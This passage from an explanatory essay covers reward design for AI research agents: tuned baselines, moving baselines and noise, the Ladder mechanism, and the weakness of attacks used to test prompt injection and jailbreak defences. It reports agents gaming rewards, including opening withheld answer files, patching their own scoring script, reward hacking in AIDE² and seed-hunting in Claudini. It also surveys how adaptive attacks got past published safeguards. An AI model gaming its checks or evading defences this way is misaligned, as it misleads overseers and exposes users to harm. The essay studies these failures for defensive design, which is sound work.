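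Calling the baselines "simple" is also imprecise, since the prompt asked only for a reasonable baseline. Of the 157 scored scripts, 85 used boosted decision trees and 47 used PyTorch, the neural-network library. A baseline that matches the published method shows that the task didn't need that method, but the task may still have needed a neural network.

The comparison used published scores, so the budgets weren't equal. For one task, the published score was the best of 488 configurations of the study's own model. That search favours the deep-learning method, which makes a match by a single half-hour script more impressive.

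### Isolation, context and computing time

Ellington and colleagues ran each attempt in a sealed container that could reach the language model but nothing else on the internet, and they kept the test answers outside the container. In an audit, they found that every network request had gone to a permitted address.

The one gap was that the researchers told the agent to read each task's documentation, which stated the published score for at least 23 of the 36 tasks. The agent read it in every attempt. Knowing the score doesn't reveal the test answers, and an agent with a single run has little chance to act on it. No script in the main experiment used the score. It could matter more when the agent has more time, and in two five-hour attempts the agent used published scores to estimate how its own submission would do.

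A separate experiment on nine tasks withheld the documentation. The agent reached a median strength of 0.88 when given the paper with its scores masked, a bare description of the data, and all the training data. It reached 0.82 without any text from the paper. It reached 0.62 with a tenth of the training data and 0.17 with none. The data evidently mattered more than the paper, and the agent could build fairly strong baselines without being told what score to aim for.

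Extra computing time helped a little. Ellington and colleagues compared five ways of using it on the same nine tasks, with a higher reasoning setting.

| Arrangement | Mean strength |
|---|---|
| One script, 30 minutes | 0.88 |
| One script, 150 minutes | 0.88 |
| Best of five scripts, chosen on validation data | 0.90 |
| Ten rounds of revision | 0.92 |
| Revision for five hours | 0.96 |

None of the differences from the single script was statistically significant. The arrangements with longer scripts or repeated revision also had access to documentation that stated published scores, while the other two did not. The table therefore gives weak evidence that a longer search produces a stronger baseline, and better evidence that a short search already achieves most of the improvement.

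### Blind spots, collusion and cheating by the tuner

A tuner built from the same model as the research agent may overlook the same things. Ellington and colleagues used only one model, and its repeated attempts at a task were usually close in strength, with a median range of 0.10. Running the same model again may therefore reveal little about what it overlooks.

In one task, the agent had to predict finger forces from recordings of muscle activity. Its median strength was 1.01 with the full documentation, which called for a separate model for each person and direction of movement. Without that instruction it was 0.15, even when the agent had the full text of the paper. A designer who saw only the second result would have concluded that simple methods fail on this problem.

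A research agent could also learn to exploit such gaps. On six of the 36 tasks, the automatic baselines recovered less than half of the published gain. All six supplied raw sequences or molecular structures instead of tables of features, though the model did well on several other tasks of that kind. An agent that is rewarded for its margin over the baseline and chooses its own problems would drift towards problems the tuner handles badly. Using tuners from several developers, or occasionally a human specialist, would make the gaps harder to exploit.

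The two models have less reason to collude than it may seem, because their rewards add up to N − B₀, which doesn't depend on B. Two copies of a model that cared about their combined reward would gain nothing by keeping the tuned baseline low. They would gain from a lower starting score, so the designer should measure B₀. Deducting computing time from the tuner's reward would also give them a reason to collude, since their combined reward would then be highest if the tuner did nothing. A fixed computing budget avoids this. The models could still collude for other reasons, for instance if both want the project to look successful.

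The tuner also has its own reason to cheat. It could train for too long, look for the test answers or exploit a leak in the data, and any of these would make a real improvement look worthless. Ellington and colleagues dropped one task from their computing-time comparison because the number of times a row was repeated in the test file revealed its label. In eight attempts, the agent tried to open a withheld file containing the published results or the trivial predictor, although it had no reward at stake. The designer should retrain the tuner's baseline from scratch and inspect its code, as with the agent's submission.

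Honest tuners can overfit too. In 102 of the 153 attempts that reported a validation score, the baseline did better on validation data than on the test. Validation scores were still useful for choosing between attempts. Picking the attempt with the highest validation score for each task gave a mean strength of 0.92, compared with 0.88 for the median attempt and 0.93 for a perfect choice. So the tuner can use validation data to choose a baseline, but the reward should come from the held-out test.

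### Cost, and whether anyone has trained agents this way

A shared baseline, like a frozen one, can serve many attempts, but an agent that keeps choosing new problems needs a new baseline each time, which doubles the number of runs. The compute required also varies widely. Ellington and colleagues gave each script half an hour on four processor cores. Scoring one submission in AlgoPerf's main track took about 3,469 hours on a machine with eight graphics processors, even after the organisers had cut the number of settings from 20 to five to save money and limit overfitting.

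No published work appears to have trained a research agent against a tuner rewarded for strengthening the baseline. AlgoPerf is used to compare optimizers submitted by people, JumpStart provides baselines for people to use, and Ellington and colleagues tested a finished model without rewarding it. *Build, Don't Play* (2026) describes a related system, in which research agents with separate roles develop a program that plays the video game Hearthstone Battlegrounds. Each claim must survive a check designed to refute it before it changes the agents' shared work. One agent builds human-like opponents for the program, which is different from tuning an older method as hard as the new one.

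JumpStart would be a good place to try the game. A designer could give a tuner an algorithm with its authors' default settings, reward the tuner for each point it adds to the score, and see how close it comes to the scores that Omi and colleagues reached with about 200 runs. That would measure the tuner's strength before any research agent's reward depended on it.

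## Measuring an agent against its own previous best

Tuning a separate baseline for every new problem takes a lot of work, so many research agents use their own best earlier result instead. The agent changes its program, runs it and compares the score with the best so far. If the new score is higher, the agent keeps the change and has to beat that score next time. If not, it restores the old program and tries something else.

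This moving baseline is appealing because it rises by itself. The designer measures the starting program once, and after that the agent can't earn reward by repeating an old trick or neglecting a rival method. But improvements get rarer and smaller as the baseline rises. *Rehearse* (2026) found this in the logs of the AutoSOTA project. In the first two rounds, 70% of the agents' changes improved the score, but from the sixth round on only 43% did, and the average gain from a successful change fell from 3.6% to 0.3%.

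### Autoresearch in FML-bench

Karpathy's autoresearch is the simplest loop of this kind. It stores only its current best program and makes a limited number of repairs when the code crashes. In May 2026, *FML-bench* compared this strategy with five more elaborate ones on 18 machine-learning research tasks. Every agent used the same language model and code editor and had 100 attempts per task. *FML-bench* fixed the starting code and scored each agent's best program on unseen test data.

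Autoresearch almost tied with the leader, The AI Scientist v2, which keeps several lines of work open at once. Autoresearch had an average normalised improvement of 0.192 and won 57.4% of its pairwise comparisons, while The AI Scientist v2 scored 0.193 and won 58.5%. The two weakest agents scored 0.132.

Under this simple rule, the agent throws away any change that doesn't help immediately, even one that would have led to later improvements. Autoresearch ranked first on tasks where changes often helped and sixth on tasks where they rarely did. The researchers then built AdaptiveSearch, which starts the same way but opens several branches once progress stalls, and it scored 0.208. They designed it after seeing the other agents' results on the same 18 tasks, so its lead might shrink on new ones. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) also notes that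 the rule forces an agent into greedy search, and that this affects which hypotheses it proposes next.

### AIDE², a loop that rewrites the agent

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Weco AI, September 2026) describes AIDE², which applies the same rule to a research agent's own code. An outer agent rewrites the code that controls how an inner agent searches and what it remembers. The inner agent works on a fixed set of research tasks with a fixed budget. It sees a public score as it works, but the outer loop grades its final solutions on private data and keeps the rewrite only if the average grade beats the previous best.

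In one eight-day run, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the loop accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites. About a quarter of the graded rewrites that the loop rejected had beaten the current agent on the public score, so the private data affected which rewrites the loop kept.

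The record is still biased under private grading, because the outer agent reads the grades of all earlier candidates and the record is the highest of many noisy results. Weco therefore tested the agents on four benchmarks that were not used to select them.

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Final agent | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1536 | 1790 | 1511 |
| MLE-Bench (data-science contests) | 0.678 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
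| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.793 | 0.404 |
| *FML-bench* (percent) | 15.0 | 19.9 | 19.6 |

The final agent beat the starting agent on all four evaluations, but its lead over the human-built agent is clear only on ALE-Bench. On MLE-Bench and FML-bench, that lead is about the size of the measurement error or smaller, and the weather result comes from three runs of one task. An earlier version, accepted at step 47, did slightly better than the final one on MLE-Bench and the weather task, so setting a new record didn't always make the agent better on other tasks.

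Reward hacking fell from 55% of 38 test cases with the starting agent to 32% with the final agent, a drop of about nine cases, although the loop had never selected for less hacking. Weco counted a kernel as a hack if it looked more than 2% faster in isolation but crashed or lost over half of that speedup inside a real training program. The human-built agent hacked in 39% of cases, only about three more than the final agent. Weco doesn't know which rewrites caused the drop in hacking.

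The final agent also included a patch to one task's scoring script, which had marked every test case as failed whenever one failed. The repair was sensible, but it may account for some of the rise in the grade. It also shows that candidates could change part of their own scoring, which a designer should prevent when rewarding an agent.

### What the gains add up to

Let S₀ be the score at the start and Sₜ the best score after attempt t. If the agent's reward for each attempt is the rise in its best score, the total over T attempts is

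(S₁ − S₀) + (S₂ − S₁) + … + (S_T − S_{T−1}) = S_T − S₀

When the rewards are added up, every score between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the total is the last score minus the first. If an agent improves a classifier from 90% to 91%, then to 91.5% and finally to 93%, it earns 1 + 0.5 + 1.5 = 3 points. If it starts at 85% and reaches the same 93%, it earns 8 points.

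An agent that controls its starting point can therefore earn five more points of reward by starting five points lower. It could write a first version with a poor learning rate and correct it on the next attempt. Group-relative training would then favour the runs that started worst, just as it favours badly tuned baselines when the agent runs both sides of a comparison.

The designer can remove this incentive by fixing the starting program and its score. S₀ is then the same for every run of a task, so the total reward differs from the final score only by a constant, which group-relative training cancels. Each new score must also be compared with the best score so far, not the latest one. If it is compared with the latest score and bad results carry no penalty, the agent can repeatedly drop from 93% to 88% and gain five points for climbing back.

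Discounting gives an agent more reason to start with a deliberately low score. Suppose a reward on attempt t is multiplied by 0.9ᵗ. Five points gained on the first attempt by recovering from that low start are worth 4.5, while five points of real progress on the tenth are worth only 1.7. Discounting also favours quick, small gains over slower research that might achieve more.

Resets can also make the problem worse. If the agent can declare a new project and supply a new starting program, it can collect the five false points again each time, for a total of 50 over ten projects. Resets do no harm if the designer chooses every starting program and decides when to reset.

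Weco chose the starting agent for AIDE², so the agent couldn't have lowered its own baseline. But the developers had made that starting agent by removing features specific to machine learning from an older one, because the new tasks were more varied. Its grade rose by 0.075, and the first 0.046 of that only brought it level with the human-built agent.

### The ratchet effect

Economists studied targets that rise with past performance long before research agents existed. Bhaskar recounts in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* that Soviet planners gave a factory a higher target in later years if it met or exceeded its current one, which gave its manager less reason to make an effort. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, modelled the manager's choice as a trade-off between a higher reward now and more ambitious targets later.

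In a simple version, the manager's bonus is this year's output minus last year's. One extra unit of output adds 1 to this year's bonus and takes 1 off next year's, unless the manager makes the same extra effort again. Managers who care about next year almost as much as this year gain very little from the extra unit, so they do better by holding back if the extra effort is at all unpleasant.

The comparison with research agents is imperfect because a better program stays better without further effort. If the reward is the difference between successive best scores, a three-point improvement earns three points whether the agent reveals it all at once or in stages. An agent can earn more by holding back when the reward isn't proportional to the improvement. With a fixed bonus for each new record, for example, it can earn six bonuses by releasing a three-point improvement in six half-point steps.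 Capping the reward for each attempt has a similar effect.

Adding up speedup ratios also rewards an agent for splitting an improvement into small steps. An agent that makes a program four times as fast in one step earns 4, but it would earn about 11.5 for doing so in ten equal steps, because each step is a speedup of about 1.15. The designer can avoid this by rewarding the logarithm of each ratio, since the logarithms add up to the logarithm of the total speedup.

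People hold back in some settings. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) found substantial ratchet effects in experiments, but competition in the labour market nearly eliminated them. *The Ratchet Effect* used nine annual surveys of managers and executives from 2011 to 2019. After a good year, managers tended to find their next targets less difficult, the opposite of what the ratchet effect predicts. Neither study involved AI agents. An agent may have no reason to hold back if training rewards each run separately, because the harder target then affects only a later run.

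### How noise raises the record

A moving baseline can rise even when nothing improves. Suppose an agent scores one unchanged method 20 times with different random seeds, and the scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The best of 20 is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the recorded best is about 0.9 points too high. If the agent is rewarded for each new record, it earns those 0.9 points without improving the method.

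The inflated record then often blocks real progress. A new method that is truly 0.5 points better would beat that record only about one time in five. If the agent rescored the old method for each comparison, the new method would score higher about three times in four.

*AutoScientists* (2026), which describes a team of agents that share one best program, points out that a false record spoils every later comparison. The agents accept a gain immediately only if it exceeds a set multiple of the noise. For a smaller gain, they rerun the program with a second seed and accept it only if both runs beat the record. If the multiple is 2 and the recorded score is accurate, the rule cuts the chance of accepting a program that is only as good as the current best from 50% to about 26%, which is still high for a loop that makes dozens of attempts.

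Some loops compare the old and new versions on the same test questions, which removes noise from differences in question difficulty. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the remaining standard error as √(v/n), where n is the number of questions and v is the variance in score change across questions. In its experiments, v ranged from about 0.03 to 0.2, so with 100 questions the standard error is between 1.7 and 4.5 percentage points. A loop can't reliably detect gains smaller than that.

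AIDE² may have had the same problem. Its seven accepted rewrites raised the grade by an average of 0.011, and Weco considers differences of 0.004 to 0.007 small compared with the variation between runs. Some of these gains may have been due to chance, though the results on other benchmarks make it unlikely that all of them were.

Very small validation sets need stricter rules for accepting a change. *ScienceClaw* (2026) analyses a case with two validation tasks, in which a useless change has the same chance p of improving or worsening the result on each. A rule that accepts any overall gain accepts the change with probability 2p − 3p², while a rule that requires both tasks to improve accepts it with probability p². If p is 0.2, the probabilities are 28% and 4%. Even under the stricter rule, the chance of accepting at least one of 20 such changes is 56%.

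Another approach is to measure the noise before crediting any improvement. The system in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) runs the program with several seeds and accepts only gains that exceed the measured noise by a set margin. It also removes the agent's edits one at a time to find which ones produced the gain. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) notes that agents in such loops can raise their scores by changing seeds or narrowing the validation data, so the designer should control the seeds and the data split.

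The margin has to grow with the number of attempts. In the example with 20 scorings, if the starting score is accurate, the chance that an unchanged method beats it at least once is 37% with a margin of one point and 3% with a margin of 1.5 points. But with a margin of 1.5 points, the agent usually gets no credit for a real improvement of one point.

### The Ladder mechanism

Machine-learning competitions face a similar problem, because contestants submit answers repeatedly and use their scores to decide what to submit next. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a rule for when a leaderboard should reveal a new score:

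1. Score the submission on hidden test data.
2. If it beats the contestant's record by more than a threshold η, round the score to the nearest multiple of η and release it as the new record.
3. Otherwise, show the old record again.

With a threshold of one point and a record of 90%, a submission that scores 90.7% gets the reply "90%", and one that scores 91.4% gets "91%". The contestant learns nothing from small fluctuations. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the threshold is η, the record can rise only about 1/η times, so the test data can influence the contestant's later choices in only a limited number of ways. Blum and Hardt count those ways and bound the chance that the score is badly wrong in any of them.

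They prove that, with a suitable threshold, the displayed record is very likely to stay close to the true score of the best submission so far. For k submissions and n test examples, the error is at most of the order of

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

This holds however the contestant chooses the submissions. With 4,000 test examples and the constant factor left out, the formula gives 0.16 for 1,000 submissions and 0.18 for a million. An error of 16 points is far too large in practice, so the guarantee is useful mainly because the error barely grows with the number of submissions. On an ordinary leaderboard, the error can grow in proportion to √(k/n).

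Blum and Hardt demonstrated the difference with an attack that needs no skill at prediction. The attacker submits random answers to yes-or-no questions, keeps the submissions that score at least 50%, and combines them by majority vote. The kept submissions match the hidden answers slightly better than chance, and the vote adds up those small advantages. On an ordinary leaderboard, the combined answers scored much better than 50%, but they did no better than guessing on new questions. The Ladder's error stayed within the range expected from chance, even when the attack was adapted to it.

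Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a photo-quality contest on the competition website Kaggle and got almost the same ranking as Kaggle had. That contest had little overfitting, so the result mainly shows that the Ladder does little harm when nobody is gaming the scores. Both experiments used a version of the Ladder that sets its own threshold at one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the record. Blum and Hardt call this test a heuristic because it ignores the many repeated comparisons and the contestant's use of earlier scores.

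A designer could use the Ladder to reward a research agent only for increases in the released record. The agent should still be free to build on smaller gains. Three real improvements of 0.4 points each would together pass a one-point threshold, but a loop that discards every change below the threshold would never combine them.

Running many agents in parallel weakens the protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a contestant holds. If 100 copies of an agent each have their own record and share what they learn, they may need about 100 times as much test data as one copy. The Ladder also scores a trained model, not the method that produced it. An agent that trains the same method with 20 seeds may find one model that is better on new data, even though the method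 hasn't improved.

### Comparisons from outside the loop

Even with a fixed start and no noise, beating a moving baseline shows only that the agent has improved on its own earlier work. An agent that honestly raises a classifier from 85% to 93% earns eight points, even if a well-tuned older classifier would have scored 94%. Similarly, the search that nearly halved a model's training time fell far short of the cuts people had already made on a public leaderboard.

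AIDE² is easier to judge because Weco included an outside comparison. On FML-bench, the final agent scored 4.9 points above the pared-down agent the loop started from, but only 0.3 above the human-built agent. An outside baseline can also be weak. On ALE-Bench, the human-built agent scored slightly below the starting agent, so beating it there means less than its two years of development might suggest. Unlike the final agent, the human-built agent also hadn't gone through a search of 99 rewrites on the selection tasks. Weco could test how much this mattered by running the same loop from the human-built agent, with the same budget, and comparing the two final agents on the four outside benchmarks.

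## Weak attacks in tests of safety defences

An agent that works on AI safety may have no older method to beat. If its task is to protect a model from misuse, it scores well when attacks on the protected model fail. A weak attack therefore makes a defence look better than it is, just as a poorly tuned baseline does for a new method. As with baselines, the people who run the attacks are usually the ones who built the defence.

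### What an attack success rate measures

Researchers usually measure a defence by the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets what they wanted. Attacks on language models include jailbreaks, in which a user gets the model to produce something its developer forbids, and prompt injections, in which text planted in an email or web page makes the model act against its user's interests. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to defeat it.

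Suppose a team tests a new chatbot defence with 200 published attacks, and the defence stops 190 of them (95%). Outside testers then study the defence and make 200 attempts of their own, and it stops 20 (10%). On the unprotected chatbot, the published attacks succeed 60% of the time and the testers' attempts succeed 95% of the time.

| Attacks | Success without the defence | Success with the defence | Reduction |
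|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set | 60% | 5% | 55 points |
| Adaptive | 95% | 90% | 5 points |

The defence is the same in both rows. A team that ran only the fixed set would report a reduction 50 points larger than the defence achieves against a determined attacker.

Weak attacks, like weak baselines, can result from too little searching. Nobody can try every attack, so the strongest one found may be weaker than the strongest that exists, and a short search makes the defence look safer than it is. A weak attack distorts the defence's own score, whereas a weak baseline distorts only the margin by which the new method beats it, not the new method's score.

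The rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. About 3% of the attempts worked, with rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even 0.5% is little protection against a persistent attacker. If each attempt works with probability p, independently of the others, then

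chance that at least one of k attempts works = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of getting past a defence and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 500 attempts succeeds is 92%. Real attempts aren't independent, since people learn from their failures and some targets are harder than others. Still, a defence that blocks nearly every attempt can fail on nearly every target when attackers can keep trying.

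Results can also depend on the model and on the judge, the method that decides whether an attack succeeded. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compared seven language models and found that their ranking changed with the measure of success. A defence that paraphrases the user's request cut the attack success rate from 45% to 5% on one model. On another, the rate was 50% without the defence and 60% with it. These figures are provisional because they come from a simple rule-based judge, but a team that tested only the first model could honestly report a large gain.

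### Image defences from 2018 to 2024

Researchers first ran into this problem with image classifiers. An adversarial example is a photograph altered so slightly that people don't notice the change, but the classifier mislabels it. Researchers score a defence by its robust accuracy, the share of photographs that the classifier still labels correctly under attack.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that ICLR, a leading conference, had accepted that year. All nine papers claimed robustness against an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier. Seven of the defences disrupted the signal that standard attacks follow, so those attacks failed even though the classifier was still easy to fool. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven completely and one partly, reducing four to 0% accuracy, while keeping to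 each paper's own limit on how far an image could change.

Adversarial training held up. This method trains the classifier on altered photographs and keeps generating new ones against the current version of the classifier. It kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, which was consistent with the original claims.

Other researchers responded by testing their defences adaptively. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of papers doing so rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. But when Tramèr and colleagues attacked 13 defences from leading conferences, they substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Many researchers had reused an attack designed for an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques,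 and their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. They contacted the teams behind all 13 defences, and all agreed that the attacks worked except one team, which didn't reply.

Several of these papers had also claimed that adding their defence to adversarial training made it stronger. In many cases the combination was less robust than adversarial training alone, so the authors had both chosen a weak attack and failed to beat the simple baseline.

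In a more recent case, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) cut one defence's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 11%. Re-tests can also make a defence look weaker than it is. An earlier version of the same report contained wrong results because a bug allowed changes to images ten times larger than the defence's stated limit.

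### Twelve language-model defences re-tested

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest re-test of language-model defences. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences. For each, they chose the kind of automated attack they thought most likely to work and gave it plenty of computing power.

| Defence | Approach | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
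|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Extra markers or reminders in the prompt | over 95% |
| RPO | An optimised instruction in the prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training on known attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Training on known attacks | every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Training on known attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate filter | over 90% |
| PIGuard | A separate filter | 71% |
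| Data Sentinel | A secret check on the input | every case tested |
| MELON | A second run for comparison | 95% |

Most of the original papers reported attack success rates near zero. The fixed attacks that come with AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for prompt injection, had a success rate of 2% against MetaSecAlign and as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching.

Against MELON, the automated search succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95% with it, so persistence alone accounted for most of its success. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) reports that Schwinn and Geisler reached 100% against Circuit Breakers with three small changes to the attack used in the original evaluation. That original attack closely resembles a baseline run with poor settings.

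Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. On a shared subset of cases, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. The two sides had unequal resources, since hundreds of people were competing with one search program, but the result means that surviving an automated attack is weak evidence of safety.

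The re-test measured whether a well-resourced attacker could get past each defence, not how much effort it took. It also didn't use the same benchmarks for all 12 defences, so they can't be ranked from the table. Nasr and colleagues still see some value in filters, which use few resources and stop unsophisticated attacks.

### Defences that have held up since

A later paper, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), ran fixed and adaptive attacks against the same set of defences and found much smaller gaps between the two kinds of attack than Nasr and colleagues did. Averaged over the defences, the highest success rate rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones on one small model, and by 11.5 points on another. The two studies used different defences, models and attacks, and adaptive testing in the later one was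 so expensive that it covered only 40 cases per model, chosen because they were vulnerable.

The defences with the best record don't depend on the model's judgement. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence configurations against an adaptive attacker that tried to extract secrets from a model. Every configuration that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter written in ordinary code, which checked each reply before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. If those attacks were independent, the true leak rate against that attacker would probably be below 0.02%. Checking replies for known secrets is also easier than recognising harmful advice.

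*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) combines a mathematical guarantee that planted text can never authorise an action with a defence whose effectiveness is measured by testing. No adaptive attack broke the guarantee. The tested defence stopped 94% of a fixed set of injections and did only modestly worse against adaptive ones. The results are encouraging, but the defence's own developers ran the tests, although with a different model as the attacker.

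In June 2026, it was still unknown whether other defences of this type, which check an agent's actions from outside the model, would keep attack success near zero under a strong adaptive attack. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) notes this gap and sets out a test protocol in which the attacker knows the policy that the defence enforces.

### Standard suites and public leaderboards

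One remedy is to stop letting researchers choose the attacks used to test their own defences. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found that researchers often tuned these attacks badly. The paper introduces AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks on image classifiers that needs no tuning. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than reported in all but two cases, and more than 10% lower for 13 classifiers. They recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, not as the strongest possible attack.

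RobustBench, a public leaderboard, is built on this suite. Its maintainers run the evaluation themselves instead of accepting authors' figures (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020). They exclude three kinds of defence that tend to defeat standard attacks without making the classifier much safer, such as those that add randomness. The software flags results that may be unreliable, and a separate column gives the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found, including with adaptive attacks from outside the project.

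In an early copy of the RobustBench leaderboard, with entries up to late 2020, adversarial training from 2018 scored 44.0% robust accuracy and the best entry scored 65.9%, so the field had made progress. But four published defences scored between 0% and 1.4%, where a classifier with no defence scores 0%.

Standard tests also have weaknesses. Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of a defence that only looks robust, and cautioned that the list might not cover every case. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) reports that other researchers nonetheless began to treat the absence of those signs as sufficient proof of robustness. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) found that simple detectors could spot nearly all of the images altered by AutoAttack. A detector could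 therefore do extremely well against AutoAttack and still miss an attacker who tried to avoid detection.

### Outside attackers, prizes and stated budgets

Alternatively, someone else can attack each defence individually. Prizes give outsiders a reason to try hard, much as rewarding a separate tuner for each point encourages careful tuning of a baseline. In the competition run by Nasr and colleagues, the top contestant won $8,000, and the shortest successful attack on each challenge earned $200. Contestants therefore kept submitting after their first success, which helps explore a defence but makes the share of successful submissions hard to interpret. In one challenge, that share was higher for most models with the PromptGuard filter than without it.

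Research agents can now do some of this work. *Claudini* (2026) gave coding agents more than 30 published attack methods and a fixed computing budget, and asked them to develop better attacks. The best new method succeeded on 80% of 40 unseen requests against a safety filter from OpenAI, compared with 47.5% for the best existing method. The new methods reached a 100% success rate against the large version of MetaSecAlign, while the best existing method reached 82%.

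The comparison with MetaSecAlign is the fairer one because *Claudini* tuned 25 of the older methods for it, with 100 trials each. On the task used for development, tuning cut the strongest older method's error on unseen targets from 4.02 to 2.45, while the best method from Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.26. *Claudini* warns other researchers about comparisons with untuned baselines, but it describes no such tuning for the OpenAI filter, so part of that lead may come from weak baselines.

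*Claudini* argues that no one should believe a defence's claims until it has survived attacks of this kind. Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that adaptive attacks can't be automated. The new evidence weakens that view but doesn't overturn it, since the agents mostly recombined and tuned existing methods and had full access to the models' internals. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a benchmark of published image defences, agents had to break each defence on their own. According to *Claudini*, the best agent succeeded on 21% of real defences and 75% of exercise-style ones. Newer agents may well do better.

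Testers should also state the budget behind any result, such as the number of attempts per target, the computing used and what the attacker knew. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that measured robustness depends on the attack budget, because an attacker needs only one success. Testers should also report which tests they couldn't run. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), every figure comes from an attacker who knows the defence, and the study names the one defence that wasn't tested adaptively for lack of resources.

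### Why a frozen attack suite ages faster

A frozen baseline goes out of date slowly. If an old classifier scored 79% on a test, any higher score still beats it. Someone may publish a stronger method, but that usually raises the score to beat by only a few points.

A frozen attack suite can lose its value much faster. Once the attacks are public, developers can train on them or write filters that recognise them, and passing the suite is then little evidence that a defence will stop new attacks. Real attackers also abandon whatever the defence blocks. A single new attack can reduce a defence's robustness from 95% to 10%, because robustness depends on the worst case.

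Defences for language models quickly beat AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but Nasr and colleagues report that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaks, warns that new techniques may keep undermining existing safeguards. Dziemian and colleagues plan to refresh their benchmark every quarter through new competitions.

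AutoAttack seems to have stayed effective for longer. By 2021, the best RobustBench entry for CIFAR-10 had a robust accuracy of 66.58% under AutoAttack and 66.56% under the strongest attack known. The attacker there can change pixels only within a small, fixed limit, and so has far fewer options than an attacker who can write any text. The leaderboard also excluded the defences most likely to produce misleading results under AutoAttack.

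### Rewarding an agent for a robust defence

Suppose a designer rewards a research agent for the share of targets that its defence protects, and lets the agent run the attacks. The table compares three attempts, using the earlier formula.

| Attempt | Chance that one try succeeds | Tries per target | Measured robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 100 | 13% |
| B | 2% | 10 | 82% |
| C | 1% | 100 | 37% |

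Attempts A and B have equally good defences, but B earns almost 70 points more because it attacked each target only 10 times. Attempt C's defence is twice as hard to get through, but it still earns far less than B. Group-relative training would reinforce B's short test. In the toy model of tuning, an agent that ran both sides could expect a false gain of about 4.5 points from 50 runs, so the incentive to weaken an attack can be much stronger than the incentive in that model.

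If the attacks are frozen, the agent can't control their strength, but it can still earn reward by learning to recognise them. It can also disrupt the signal they follow, as seven of the nine image defences did in 2018. Hiding some of the attacks helps only if they differ enough from the ones the agent can see. *EvalSafetyGap* distinguishes held-out attacks, which test whether a defence generalises within a known range, from a new adaptive attack, which tests whether the defence has created other weaknesses.

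The designer therefore needs a separate attacker who starts after the defence is final. This attacker should know everything about the defence, unlike the tuner of a baseline, who shouldn't see the agent's method. The designer should set the attacker's budget and the rules for a valid attack, and check successes independently, because automated attackers cheat too. In one *Claudini* run, the agent ran out of real improvements and began to exceed a fixed length limit and search for lucky random seeds. Its training score improved, but the attacks didn't work on unseen targets.

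The reward must also depend on ordinary usefulness, because a chatbot can resist every attack by refusing every request. The protocol for defences outside the model accounts for this by comparing how much of its normal work an agent can do with and without the defence.

The main obstacle is effort, because every new defence needs its own attack. A designer could reduce the work by testing most defences against a fixed suite of attacks and only a random sample against a full adaptive attack, with a large penalty for defences that pass the first test and fail the second. Saving the adaptive attack for the end of training would take even less work, but by then the agent would have spent all of training learning to beat the fixed suite. The history of image defences suggests that it is better to renew the attacks throughout training. Nasr and colleagues note that the only adversarial training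 to give meaningful robustness has optimised new attacks inside the training loop, and that it protects only against the range of attacks used there.

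## Simple methods that matched or beat complex ones in alignment and interpretability

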